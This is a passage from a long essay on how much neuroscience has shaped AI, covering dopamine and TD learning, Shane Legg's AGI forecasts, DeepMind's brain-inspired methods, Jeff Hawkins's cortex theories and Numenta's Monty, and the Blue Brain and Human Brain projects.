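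Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. The dopamine neurons switched from a drop in firing to a burst at different amounts, whereas the older theory predicts that they all switch at the same amount. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also tended to switch at larger rewards, as the new theory predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex. As in 1997, engineers had the idea first and neuroscientists then used it to explain the brain.

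Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the prediction-error account altogether. They proposed that when an animal receives a reward, it searches its memory for whatever came before rewards more often than chance. If a mouse hears ten tones, gets a drop of sugar water after each, and gets ten more drops without a tone, sugar follows 100% of the tones but a tone precedes only 50% of the drops. Jeong and colleagues think the animal starts from the second figure, whereas in the standard theory it learns something like the first.

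They measured dopamine release in mice in eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals surprise, the first drops should have caused the largest response, but the response grew with experience in every mouse. In another test, the researchers added drops without a tone, as in the example above. The response to the tone faded even though sugar still followed every tone. The standard theory predicts no change, at least if the animal learns only from the time between tone and reward.

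The same laboratory has since challenged the idea that animals learn a little from each experience. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The group with one minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, while the group with ten minutes needed about 9. Both took roughly an hour and a half of training, so leaving out nine of every ten trials did not slow learning. The standard theory does not explain why the learning rate *α* should grow in proportion to the time between rewards.

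Recent evidence also supports the standard theory. When no reward arrives, the TD error is *γV(s′)* − *V(s)*, so a circuit that computes it must add the current value and subtract the previous one. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to activate neurons that send signals to dopamine neurons, in mice that had not learned any task. The dopamine neurons fired more when the stimulation began and less when it ended. They also fired slightly less while it stayed constant, as expected if *γ* is below 1. The experiment shows that the circuit can compute a TD error when researchers activate it artificially, but not how much natural learning depends on it.

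*Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* calls the link between TD learning and dopamine "one of the great triumphs of computational neuroscience", but adds that the standard account is increasingly being challenged. In January 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* was still defending the rival account against an experiment that seemed to refute it. Legg's experts had a good theory of one signal in the brain and mistook it for something close to an understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Engineers could keep improving reinforcement learning without waiting for neuroscientists to settle the question.

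### How hints from the brain narrow the search

Legg thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and he collected hints from it without needing a finished theory of how it works. He noted that the brain uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, that it switches between repeating actions that were rewarded before and using a model of the world to work out the likely consequences of actions, and that it seems to reward itself for finding informative signals. He wrote in reply to a reader that as such hints accumulate, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially".

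If each hint from the brain rules out half the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand and twenty leave about one in a million. This is a good argument for studying brains, since even a vague hint helps if it rules out a large share of the designs.

But the hints have to be right and independent of one another. If each of twenty hints has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. The remaining space is a millionth of the original, but most of the time it doesn't contain the brain's design. The dispute about dopamine concerns Legg's leading example, TD learning. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the brain does not use TD learning in the form he had in mind, yet the method has worked well in machines.

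The only design for intelligence known to exist is the brain's, but engineers can use any design that works. Many researchers agreed with Kurzweil that the brain lacks the backward connections that backpropagation was thought to need, which would have to mirror the forward ones exactly. Anyone who rejected backpropagation for that reason would have discarded the method behind nearly all of today's AI. Engineers had already used it for decades when later work, discussed by Hassabis and three DeepMind colleagues, found that networks could learn well with random backward connections. The objection may therefore have been weaker than it looked.

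### The cortex and the transformer

Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists to have much more detailed wiring data soon, but thought the data would not be very enlightening on their own. He thought recordings of the cortex at work would be more useful, though somebody would still have to find a conceptual explanation. His view was closer to Gershman's later one than to Kurzweil's. He concluded that for the next five years, and probably longer, AGI researchers should not expect much help from neuroscientists who study the cortex.

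This was a good forecast. Convolutional networks transformed computer vision in those five years, but the ideas they took from research on the cortex dated from around 1960. A possible exception is dropout, which switches off a random subset of units for each training example. Hassabis and his co-authors trace it to the irregular firing of neurons, though neuroscientists knew about that long before 2009.

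Legg expected machine learning to supply the missing part instead. He guessed that within ten years it would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" good enough to play the cortex's role. A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce new examples, and he wanted one that handles events unfolding over time at several levels of detail. He named four lines of research:

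- Deep belief networks, which learn to model their data one layer at a time.
- Temporal graphical models, which represent how hidden causes change from one moment to the next as a diagram of probabilities.
- Liquid computation, which feeds a signal into a fixed tangle of connections and trains only the part that reads out the echoes.
- Slow feature analysis, which looks for properties that change slowly while the raw data change fast, such as the identity of a person walking past a camera.

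Today's language models are based not on any of these but on the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in June 2017. It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, then lets each position in the text gather information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. After many layers of this it predicts the next piece, and backpropagation trains all the layers together. The transformer has no running memory like a liquid's echoes, and nobody builds a hierarchy of timescales into it, so it must learn any hierarchy it needs.

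Legg correctly predicted that machine learning would produce powerful generative models of sequences within a decade, but he was wrong about every method he named. This suggests that a forecaster can judge the direction of a field without knowing its next idea. Transformers handle language well, but the cortex also helps an animal perceive and move, so whether they fill the role of the cortex depends on what that role is.

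The weighting step is known as attention, and it is arguably a contribution from neuroscience. Hassabis and his co-authors describe how eyes and brains concentrate on one part of a scene at a time, and how this inspired networks that take a series of "glimpses" of an image. They connect the same idea to a 2014 translation system whose form of attention the transformer extended. A glimpse network saves computation by ignoring most of the picture, but a standard transformer compares each position with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The transformer gives some information more weight, as the brain does, but without the brain's main reason for doing so, which is to save computation.

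### The date of AGI, and Tenenbaum's disagreement

For ten years Legg had predicted that AGI of roughly human level would arrive in 2025. In 2009 he tried to forecast more systematically. His most likely year was still 2025, but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised his mean to 2028. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, which makes his forecast harder to score. However, most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, so they are very unlikely to have thought it already existed.

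AGI's absence so far counts only slightly against Legg's forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a sceptic gave it 10%. Legg then gave a 60% chance to no AGI by that date and the sceptic gave 90%, so its absence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.5. The evidence against Legg will be much stronger if AGI is still absent at the end of 2036. His range left about a 5% chance of no AGI by then, assuming he split the remaining 10% evenly between dates before and after the range. If a sceptic had put that chance at 70%, the factor would be 14.

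In the first comment under the post, Carl Shulman, who also writes about the future of AI, questioned the narrow range. He argued that anyone so confident needs to explain why equally clever and well-informed people disagree. Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and trends in computing, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

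Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. Legg recalled that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field he doubted would help AGI much. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had seen, Legg said not a lot. The few papers people had sent him seemed shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

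This doesn't answer Shulman's point. Tenenbaum could be right that the dates were too confident even if cognitive science had nothing to offer engineers. Legg's distinction between the fields is also hard to defend, because TD learning, his favourite hint, grew partly out of psychologists' work on conditioning. In 2017 Hassabis and his co-authors counted psychology as part of neuroscience. They credited a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first seeing what backpropagation meant for the study of intelligence. They also took one of their challenges for AI, recognising an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, from a paper Tenenbaum co-wrote.

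Legg has hardly changed his mind about the date. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

### Experience replay

Legg mentioned in 2009 that he might write a 20-page paper with Gatsby neuroscientists on what AGI designers should know about the brain. The 2017 review by Hassabis and three colleagues is much like the paper he had in mind, though he is not one of its authors. Like Legg, they start from the search for a design. They argue that the space of possible solutions is vast and probably contains few that work, so they recommend studying the brain, the one solution known to exist. They wanted ideas at Marr's top two levels, and used likeness to biology as a guide but did not require it.

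One of their main examples is the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games at an expert level from screen pixels. It estimates how much reward each joystick move will eventually bring. After each move, it stores a record of the screen before, the move, the points won and the screen after. To learn, it draws a random batch of these records, computes a TD error for each one, and uses backpropagation to reduce the errors. It then continues playing with slightly better estimates and adds more records.

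Without the store, DQN would learn from moves in the order they happened. Successive screens are nearly identical, so it would repeatedly adjust to one part of the game and could spoil what it had learned about the others. Random batches mix old and new situations and let DQN learn from the same experience several times.

Hassabis and his co-authors write that theories of memory "directly inspired" this method, which they call experience replay. According to one prominent theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores an experience after a single exposure. It then replays the experience during sleep or rest, and the cortex gradually absorbs it. Researchers have recorded such replay in animals. The review compares DQN's store of experiences to "a very primitive hippocampus".

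The history is less direct, because Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, had introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning by 1992, three years before the best-known statement of the memory theory. According to the review itself, that theory began as a solution to a problem in artificial neural networks, which forget one task when they learn another. The theory then encouraged engineers to use a method they already had. The methods also differ, since the hippocampus tends to replay events in sequence, while DQN shuffles its records to break up the sequence.

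A less famous DeepMind method, episodic control, is a better case of transfer. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Dayan argued that an animal with little experience of a situation does best to repeat whatever worked last time. Researchers at DeepMind built this theory into a program in 2016. The program stores the best result that followed each action on each screen. On a new screen, it averages the results from the most similar stored screens and picks the action with the highest average. If the three nearest screens gave 10, 12 and 8 points after a move to the left and 4, 5 and 6 after a move to the right, the averages are 10 and 5, so it goes left. As the theory predicted, the program's advantage over ordinary deep reinforcement learning was largest early in training. A theory of memory thus led to a design that worked better for the reason the theory gave, although the most prominent AI systems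 were not built this way.

### Elastic weight consolidation

DeepMind's other main borrowing from neuroscience addressed the same forgetting problem. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, backpropagation changes connections to improve performance on B, including those that A depends on. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, protects the connections that are important for A.

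After training on A, the program saves the strength of every connection, *a<sub>i</sub>*. It then estimates how much the error on A would rise if that connection changed, which gives a measure of importance, *k<sub>i</sub>*. While it trains on B, it adjusts the current strengths *w<sub>i</sub>* to make the following sum as small as possible:

error on B + Σ *k<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>*)²

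The second part acts like a set of springs that pull each connection back to its old strength, with stiffer springs for the connections that matter more to A. Suppose a connection has strength 1 after task A and contributes (*w* − 3)² to the error on B. Training on B alone would move it to 3. With a spring of stiffness *k*, the best compromise is *w* = (3 + *k*)/(1 + *k*), so the connection moves only to 1.2 if it is important to A (*k* = 9), but to 2.8 if it matters little (*k* = 0.1).

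Hassabis and his co-authors base the idea on experiments with mice. When a mouse learns a task, some of the small spines that receive signals on its neurons grow larger and stay enlarged for months, even as it learns other things. When researchers used light to shrink these spines, the mice forgot the task. Theorists had also suggested that synapses become harder to change after repeated use.

This is a closer match than replay, and some of the experiments were only a few years old, so it is a small exception to Legg's forecast about the cortex. But the experiments show only that brains protect some connections. An engineer also needs to know which ones to protect and how strongly, and DeepMind's researchers took that from statistics. The formula follows, with some approximations, from Bayes' rule if one treats what the network learned from A as prior knowledge for B. The biology gave a reason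 to try the approach, but someone could have derived the formula without knowing about spines.

Scaling has made continual learning less urgent for companies that build large language models, but it has not solved the problem. These companies mostly avoid it by mixing many kinds of text in one long training run and leaving the model's connections fixed once it is in use.

### Grid cells

Some neurons in an area next to the hippocampus fire whenever an animal crosses any of a set of points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists call them grid cells and think they help animals keep track of where they are. The 2017 review suggests that the brain may also use such a code to organise abstract concepts. It cites a brain-imaging study of people sorting objects into categories, but cautions that the claim needs much more work.

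The next year DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that they had trained a network to work out position from speed and direction. Some of its units developed hexagonal patterns like those of grid cells. A simulated agent that used the network could navigate mazes and take new shortcuts when they opened. This looked like the kind of agreement Gershman values.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in 2022. They trained many such networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grid cells. The hexagonal patterns depended on particular choices, above all how the researchers represented position in the answers they trained the network to give. If they are right, the task alone does not lead to grid cells, and a researcher who already knows what the brain looks like can keep adjusting a network until it matches. The shortcuts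 are separate evidence that the agent's map was useful, regardless of what caused the hexagonal patterns.

### DeepMind after 2017

The review came out a month after the transformer. It listed abilities that AI could borrow from the brain, including intuitive physics, learning from few examples, transferring skills to new situations, and planning by imagination. It predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" to progress in these areas, but the largest advances of the next few years came from scaling up transformers. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. By then, Hassabis himself thought the peak of inspiration from neuroscience might have passed. Large language models are now central to the combined company's work.

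DeepMind continued to publish neuroscience, but its study of dopamine with Dabney applied an idea from AI to the brain. "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" had claimed only a modest role for neuroscience in past AI research, saying that it had rarely provided complete solutions and had more often raised good questions and suggested where to look for a mechanism.

One of their proposals, which borrows neuroscientists' methods rather than a theory of intelligence, has grown into its own field. They recommended studying trained networks the way neuroscientists study brains, by recording from single units, mapping what each responds to, and disabling parts to see what fails. They pointed out that AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can inspect every component of a network and change it at will. Researchers used experiments of this kind to search for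 a global workspace in Claude.

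## Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, thinks engineers need a finished theory of the brain, whereas Legg thought they could build on hints from the brain without one. In a talk summarised in UCTV's *Intelligence and Machines* (2012), Hawkins argued that machine intelligence is possible only if people first understand how the brain works and then build systems on the same principles.

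Hawkins published a theory of the cortex in 2004 and co-founded a company, Numenta, the next year to turn it into software. He has since revised much of the theory and has given more than one date for completing it.

### The first theory: memory and prediction

*On Intelligence* (Hawkins and Blakeslee, 2004) starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, with six layers of cells and columns of cells running through them, whether a region deals with sight, touch or speech. Mountcastle suggested that every region runs the same algorithm. Hawkins proposed that this algorithm stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict the next input. The researcher Steven Byrnes later built a separate argument on Mountcastle's suggestion.

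An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), describes the mechanism in detail. Each region of the cortex learns recurring sequences. It gives each one a "name", a group of cells that stays active while the sequence lasts, and passes only the name up to the next region. While a song plays, activity in the lower region changes with every note, but the region above receives a steady signal. The same process runs downwards when a person acts. Someone reciting the Gettysburg Address turns one stored pattern into phrases, then words, then mouth movements. They can also type the speech without relearning it, because only the last steps differ.

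A region also has to turn a general expectation into a specific one. Suppose a listener knows a tune in which the next note is a fifth above the last. The higher region partly activates every column that stands for a fifth, such as C to G, D to A or E to B. The listener has just heard a D, which partly activates every column for an interval that starts on D. Only the column for D to A receives both signals, so the region predicts an A. This would explain how people can follow a familiar tune in a new key.

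If a prediction fails, the unexpected input travels up the hierarchy until it reaches a region that can interpret it. Hawkins thought that planning and movement work the same way, and that the cortex moves an arm by predicting that it will see the arm move.

Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, and tianpan.co credits Hawkins with having the right objective long before the field settled on it. But AI researchers could have taken it from earlier work. In 1951 Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter of a text, and in 2003 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word. Hawkins's theory also has every region constantly predicting its own input, whereas a transformer makes its prediction only at the output. In Marr's terms, Hawkins was close to right about the problem to solve, but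 so far he has been wrong about the algorithm that would solve it in machines.

### Numenta's sequence memory

Numenta's main software, hierarchical temporal memory, implemented the part of Hawkins's theory about sequences but in practice used little of the hierarchy. If it has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, then to predict what follows C, it must remember how the sequence began. It represents each input with a set of columns, each containing several cells. C always activates the same columns, but it activates different cells within them depending on whether the sequence started with A or X. The cells activated after A predict D, and those activated after X predict Y.

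This gives a simple measure of surprise:

anomaly score = 1 − (active columns that the software predicted ÷ all active columns)

If an input activates 40 columns and the software predicted 30 of them, the score is 0.25. Noisy data cause many small surprises, so the software raises an alarm only if recent scores are unusually high compared with earlier ones.

Numenta sold this as Grok, a program that monitored servers on Amazon's cloud for unusual behaviour. *After nine years of research, Numenta finally has apps* (2014) noted that the work had taken longer than expected.

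In 2015 Numenta published a benchmark it had designed for detecting anomalies in 58 streams of data, such as server loads and taxi demand. The scoring rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. Numenta's detector came first in the company's comparison with about 70 points out of 100, although an outside programmer's entry later came within a point of it. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh pointed out in 2021 that the taxi data contain several unusual days that nobody had labelled, so a detector could lose points for correctly flagging them.

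Numenta also compared its software with an LSTM, a type of neural network with a running memory that was then standard for sequences. The two predicted demand for New York taxis about equally well. When the researchers altered the daily pattern partway through, Numenta's software adapted faster, because it learned from each data point as it arrived, while the LSTM had to be retrained periodically. This is a real advantage, but predicting taxi demand is a very small part of what Hawkins meant by intelligence.

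### "Less than five years"

The headline of The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (March 2014) suggested that Hawkins's approach "could kill off neural networks". The article also noted that the internet giants had gathered vast stores of data for training learning algorithms. That December, Hawkins told a Silicon Valley conference that reverse engineering the cortex was the fastest way to intelligent machines. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (Jurvetson, 2014) quotes his forecast from a press report: "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe."

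| When he said it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Principles inspired by biology will drive many of the advances in computing in the coming decade | Too loose to score; neural networks did drive many, but not by Numenta's methods |
| December 2014 | Reverse engineering of the cortex finished in less than five years | Missed |
| Around 2020 | The job finished within 20 years | Open until about 2040 |

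The first forecast comes from BrainFacts' *Dialogues Lecture* (2007), a summary of Hawkins's talk to the Society for Neuroscience. The second is the most useful because it has a deadline. Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence Now* took it to mean that computers would think and reason on their own by 2020. Hawkins may have meant only that his team would understand the cortex by then, with the machines to follow, but that did not happen either.

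Hawkins himself supplied the best evidence that he had been further from finishing than he thought. Three years into his five-year forecast, he gave a talk at MIT titled *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?* He argued that we had, and that the missing half was location. Around 2020 he guessed that finishing would take up to another 20 years, so his estimate of the remaining time had grown about fourfold while he was making what he considered his largest discoveries. This is the pattern Kuipers described, in which understanding a problem better reveals how hard it is.

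### The second theory: a thousand brains

Hawkins presented the revised theory to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). It keeps prediction and the common algorithm but changes what a column does. In the first version, the cortex forms a representation of a complete object, such as a face, only as signals rise through the hierarchy. In the second, each of many thousands of columns learns models of complete objects, even if it receives input from only a fingertip or a small patch of the retina.

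In Hawkins's theory, a cortical column stores each sensation at a location in a reference frame, a set of internal coordinates attached to the object being sensed. He proposed that columns do this with cells similar to the grid cells that track an animal's position. Columns that sense different parts of an object then compare their guesses about what it is and settle on one that fits all their input, a process he calls voting.

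Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) argue in *The Thousand Brains Project* that the brain represents abstract concepts, as well as objects, in reference frames. On this view, a person thinking about mathematics or politics is moving through a kind of space.

### Recognising a cup by touch

Suppose a system has learned models of a mug, a cup without a handle and a soup can, all 10 centimetres tall, and touches one with a single finger. It adds a point to an object's score if a sensation fits that object's model at the expected location, and subtracts one if it doesn't. The scores below are invented.

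| What the finger does | Mug | Cup | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches a curved wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves up 7 cm and feels a thin rim with a hollow behind it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moves to where the mug's handle should be and feels a curved bar | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The first touch provides almost no information, because the finger could be at any height on any of the three. After the second, the system can infer both the shape and the finger's starting height. The rim is at 10 centimetres in its models, so the finger must have started at 3. The movement between two sensations therefore carries as much information as the sensations do. A list of parts without locations could not distinguish a mug from a bowl with the same curves and colours.

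The system chooses the third movement by overlaying its models of the two leading candidates and finding the point where they differ most, which is the handle. Each hypothesis also includes the object's rotation, so if the finger finds empty space, the object may still be a mug with its handle on another side, and the system has to try again.

A second finger makes this faster. If the first finger is on the rim of a mug turned a certain way, the system can calculate where on the mug the second finger must be. If that point is on the handle and the second finger feels a curved bar, both columns gain evidence for that mug in that position. Each finger has to feel part of a mug, and the distance between the fingers has to fit as well.

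### Monty

The Thousand Brains Project, which began inside Numenta, built this design into a program called Monty, named after Mountcastle. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues showed Monty 77 household objects from 14 angles each, then tested it on them in a simulator. Monty's "eye" sees only a small patch of an object's surface at a time, including the patch's depth. Shape counts for more than colour, because a surface at the wrong angle lowers a hypothesis's score, while a wrong colour only fails to raise it.

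Monty identified 98.6% of the objects at familiar angles and 93.0% at new ones. At new angles and with noise added to its sensor input, it identified 88.1%. When the researchers also made every surface the same intense blue, it identified 73.1%, though people would find some of the objects hard to tell apart without their colours.

They then compared Monty with a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. They fixed Monty's viewpoint so that neither system could look round the back of an object. After one view of each object, Monty was right about 50% of the time and a vision transformer trained from scratch about 30%, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A transformer already trained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at working out which way they were turned. When the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, Monty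 kept nearly all it had learned, while the transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned later ones.

Leadholm and colleagues estimate that the pre-trained transformer needed 528 million times as many operations to learn as Monty did. Nearly all of that gap comes from pre-training, in which the transformer went through 14 million images 90 times, for a total of 1.26 billion views, compared with 1,078 for Monty. The same pre-training can serve many other tasks, so counting all of it toward this one exaggerates the difference.

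The comparison also favours a system with built-in three-dimensional geometry. Monty's designers gave it coordinates and rotations, and during learning they supplied each object's identity and orientation. The transformer had to learn from pictures how objects look when they rotate. Such a strong inductive bias is a legitimate way to learn from little data, but it helps only on problems that fit it. The tests also used only objects Monty had already learned. Recognising an unfamiliar mug as a mug, which pre-trained networks do well, is a different problem. Leadholm and colleagues don't claim that Monty is better than deep learning in general, and they acknowledge that it can't yet handle moving objects or change the world by its own actions.

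Monty's design can be traced to neuroscience more clearly than that of most systems whose makers cite the brain. But part of it can also be traced to robotics, and engineers could have arrived at much of it without a theory of the cortex. Robots have long found their position on a map by keeping many guesses, updating each one as they move and dropping those that no longer fit. Leadholm and colleagues cite robotics researchers who had already treated recognising an object as finding one's position on it.

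### The evidence from neuroscience

The Nobel laureate Eric Kandel endorsed Hawkins's *On Intelligence* for combining existing ideas about the cortex in an original way, while Legg wrote in 2009 that little in the book was original. Both remarks are about the book's originality, not whether its theory is true.

The best-supported part of Hawkins's theory is that different areas of the cortex can do similar work. When surgeons redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that area learned to process images. The theory also relies on cortical columns, for which the evidence is weaker. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that nobody had found a function for the column. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye and others have almost none, yet both groups seem to see equally well. Hawkins's theory could still be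 right, because a unit of computation need not have borders visible under a microscope, but the anatomy would then support it less.

The second theory depends on its reference frames. Researchers have reported cells with grid-like patterns outside the area where they are usually found, including in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. But these cells tracked where the rat was in its enclosure. The theory requires cells in every column that track where a fingertip or a patch of retina is on an object, which nobody has yet shown.

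Soon after Hawkins founded his company, the computer scientist Kassan made the broader objection that neuroscience had no unifying theory, so nobody knew what to build. Hawkins's answer was that he would supply the theory, but twenty years later neuroscientists still haven't agreed on one. Kassan also calculated that a program with one line of code for each synapse in the cortex would be 25 million times larger than Microsoft Windows. But as Hawkins put it in 2018, in a passage quoted by OSnews, "You do not have to emulate the entire brain." Mountcastle's idea is a good answer to Kassan's calculation, since a program that repeats one algorithm can be short.

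### Whether AI had to wait

Hawkins's claim that building intelligent machines requires understanding the brain now depends on what he means by intelligent. In 2004 he discussed John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Hawkins wrote that the room would understand Chinese if it had a memory that could predict the next character and what would happen next in the story. "Prediction, not behavior, is the proof of intelligence," he concluded. Language models meet that test almost literally, and their developers built them without first working out how the brain makes predictions.

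By 2021 Hawkins had changed his standard. *A Thousand Brains*, which has a chapter titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", lists continual learning, movement and reference frames as requirements alongside prediction. These are reasonable requirements, and today's systems are weak at some of them. But he added them after machines had begun to do well at prediction, so they can't show that AI had to wait for the science of the cortex.

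Critics have also complained about how long Hawkins's work has taken. He replied in 2014 that progress was "incremental but also exponential", and that his path was still the quickest. Hardly anyone else was working on it. He told his MIT audience that Numenta had 12 people, and OSnews reported that he funded it all himself, while Google was said to have spent $400 million on DeepMind. A dozen people failing to explain the cortex in five years doesn't refute his theory, but Hawkins knew the size of his team when he made the forecast, so it doesn't excuse the date. Deep learning also started with smaller budgets than it has now. Eight researchers wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and the money came after larger models kept giving better results. Monty has not yet shown that kind of improvement beyond recognising objects.

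Numenta also worked on transformers, so it did not depend entirely on Hawkins's theory. Most neurons in the brain are inactive at any moment, and Numenta used this as a model for making transformers run faster on ordinary processors. In January 2025 it announced that the Thousand Brains Project would become a separate non-profit, led by Viviane Clay with a team of seven.

Hawkins was still presenting the Thousand Brains Project's principles in December 2025, in its *2026 and Beyond* (2025). The project's goals for 2026 were to expand its community, build a platform that others can use and add capabilities. Its *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists 197 changes to Monty's code in three months, a prototype link to a physics simulator that roboticists use, and continued debugging of how Monty models objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. The team was also testing Monty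 on medical ultrasound, where a probe moves over a body much as a finger moves over a cup.

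## Projects to simulate and map the brain

Hawkins worked with about a dozen people to find a theory of the cortex. Researchers in two public programmes, which had far more money, hoped that detailed data would lead to the theory. The European Union's Human Brain Project grew out of a plan to simulate the whole human brain. In the United States, a programme called MICrONS paid researchers to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and use what they learned to improve machine learning algorithms.

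### Markram's ten-year forecast

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram and IBM started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, to simulate a column of rat cortex neuron by neuron. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a 2009 TED talk in Oxford, Markram said a simulated human brain would follow. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised that if the project succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience (Markram 2009).

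Markram's laboratory had spent 15 years cataloguing the neurons of the cortex and the rules by which they connect. It built digital models of tens of thousands of neurons, packed them into a virtual column and looked for the points where their branches crossed and could form synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Markram said that a handful of equations was enough to simulate the activity, but that he needed a very big computer. Each neuron required about as much calculation as one laptop can do, so the column required the equivalent of 10,000 laptops.

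Those figures don't fit his date. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many as the column. Simulating it in the same detail would take 23 doublings of computing power, or 23 years even at one doubling a year. Simpler model neurons or better software could have shortened the wait, but Markram's method relied on detail.

The claim soon weakened. The summary printed with Markram (2012) in *Scientific American* said only that by 2020 digital brains "may be able to" represent a single cell or even the whole brain. When the ten years were up, *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that nobody had simulated a human brain. Blue Brain, which closed at the end of 2024, is best known for a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 neurons in less than a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

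### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013, the European Commission chose Markram's larger proposal as one of two ten-year "flagship" projects, each with a budget of about €1 billion. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, point out that the Commission was offering only about half of the money. Researchers across Europe were supposed to raise the rest from other funders, and the project's managers would then decide whose work to accept. The project ended up with €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

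In spring 2014 the managers announced a second phase with much less experimental neuroscience. They dropped research on monkeys and the whole programme on cognition, whose 18 lead researchers resigned. In July, neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter calling the project neither well conceived nor well implemented. More than 500 people signed it within three days, as the news site Science|Business reported in *Brainstorm* (2014), and over 750 had signed by September. The signatories threatened to boycott the project, which depended on outside laboratories for much of its money and data. Markram said the dispute was about funding, and that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

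Frégnac and Laurent, who had both joined the project at first, objected to its science as well as its management. They accepted that simulation is essential to modern science, but argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis. In 2014 nobody had mapped in detail the connections to be simulated or formulated the hypotheses. The project's defenders replied that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that the genome project had a well-defined goal. Anyone can check whether a DNA sequence is complete, but people still disagree about what it would mean to understand a brain.

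An independent committee told the Human Brain Project to state its scientific goals more clearly and bring cognitive neuroscience back. In February 2015 the board voted to replace Henry Markram and the other two members of the executive committee with a larger body. The project then concentrated on tools for other researchers, which it eventually combined into an online platform called EBRAINS.

When the funding ended in September 2023, the project had no simulation of a human brain. It had produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. Its researchers had built a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They had also combined brain scans with mathematical models to represent individual patients, and a trial in French hospitals had enrolled 356 people to test whether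 such models help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures.

People judge this record by what they wanted from the project. Frégnac, who was still a member, told Scientific American that he saw "bits of the brain" but not the brain. Fred Wolf, a theorist who had left after signing the letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work. John Ngai, who directs the American government's BRAIN Initiative, thought that gathering data first was defensible when the way to a major goal is uncertain. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a favourable outside review that praised the atlases, the simulation tools and the work on computer chips modelled on the brain, though the leading AI systems don't run on such chips. EBRAINS is not a neutral source, since one of its two chief executives had been the project's scientific director.

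Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project, doubted that it would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, Markram's ten-year forecast is weak evidence of what neuroscientists believed in 2009, because a competition for a billion euros favours people who promise major results soon.

### MICrONS and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

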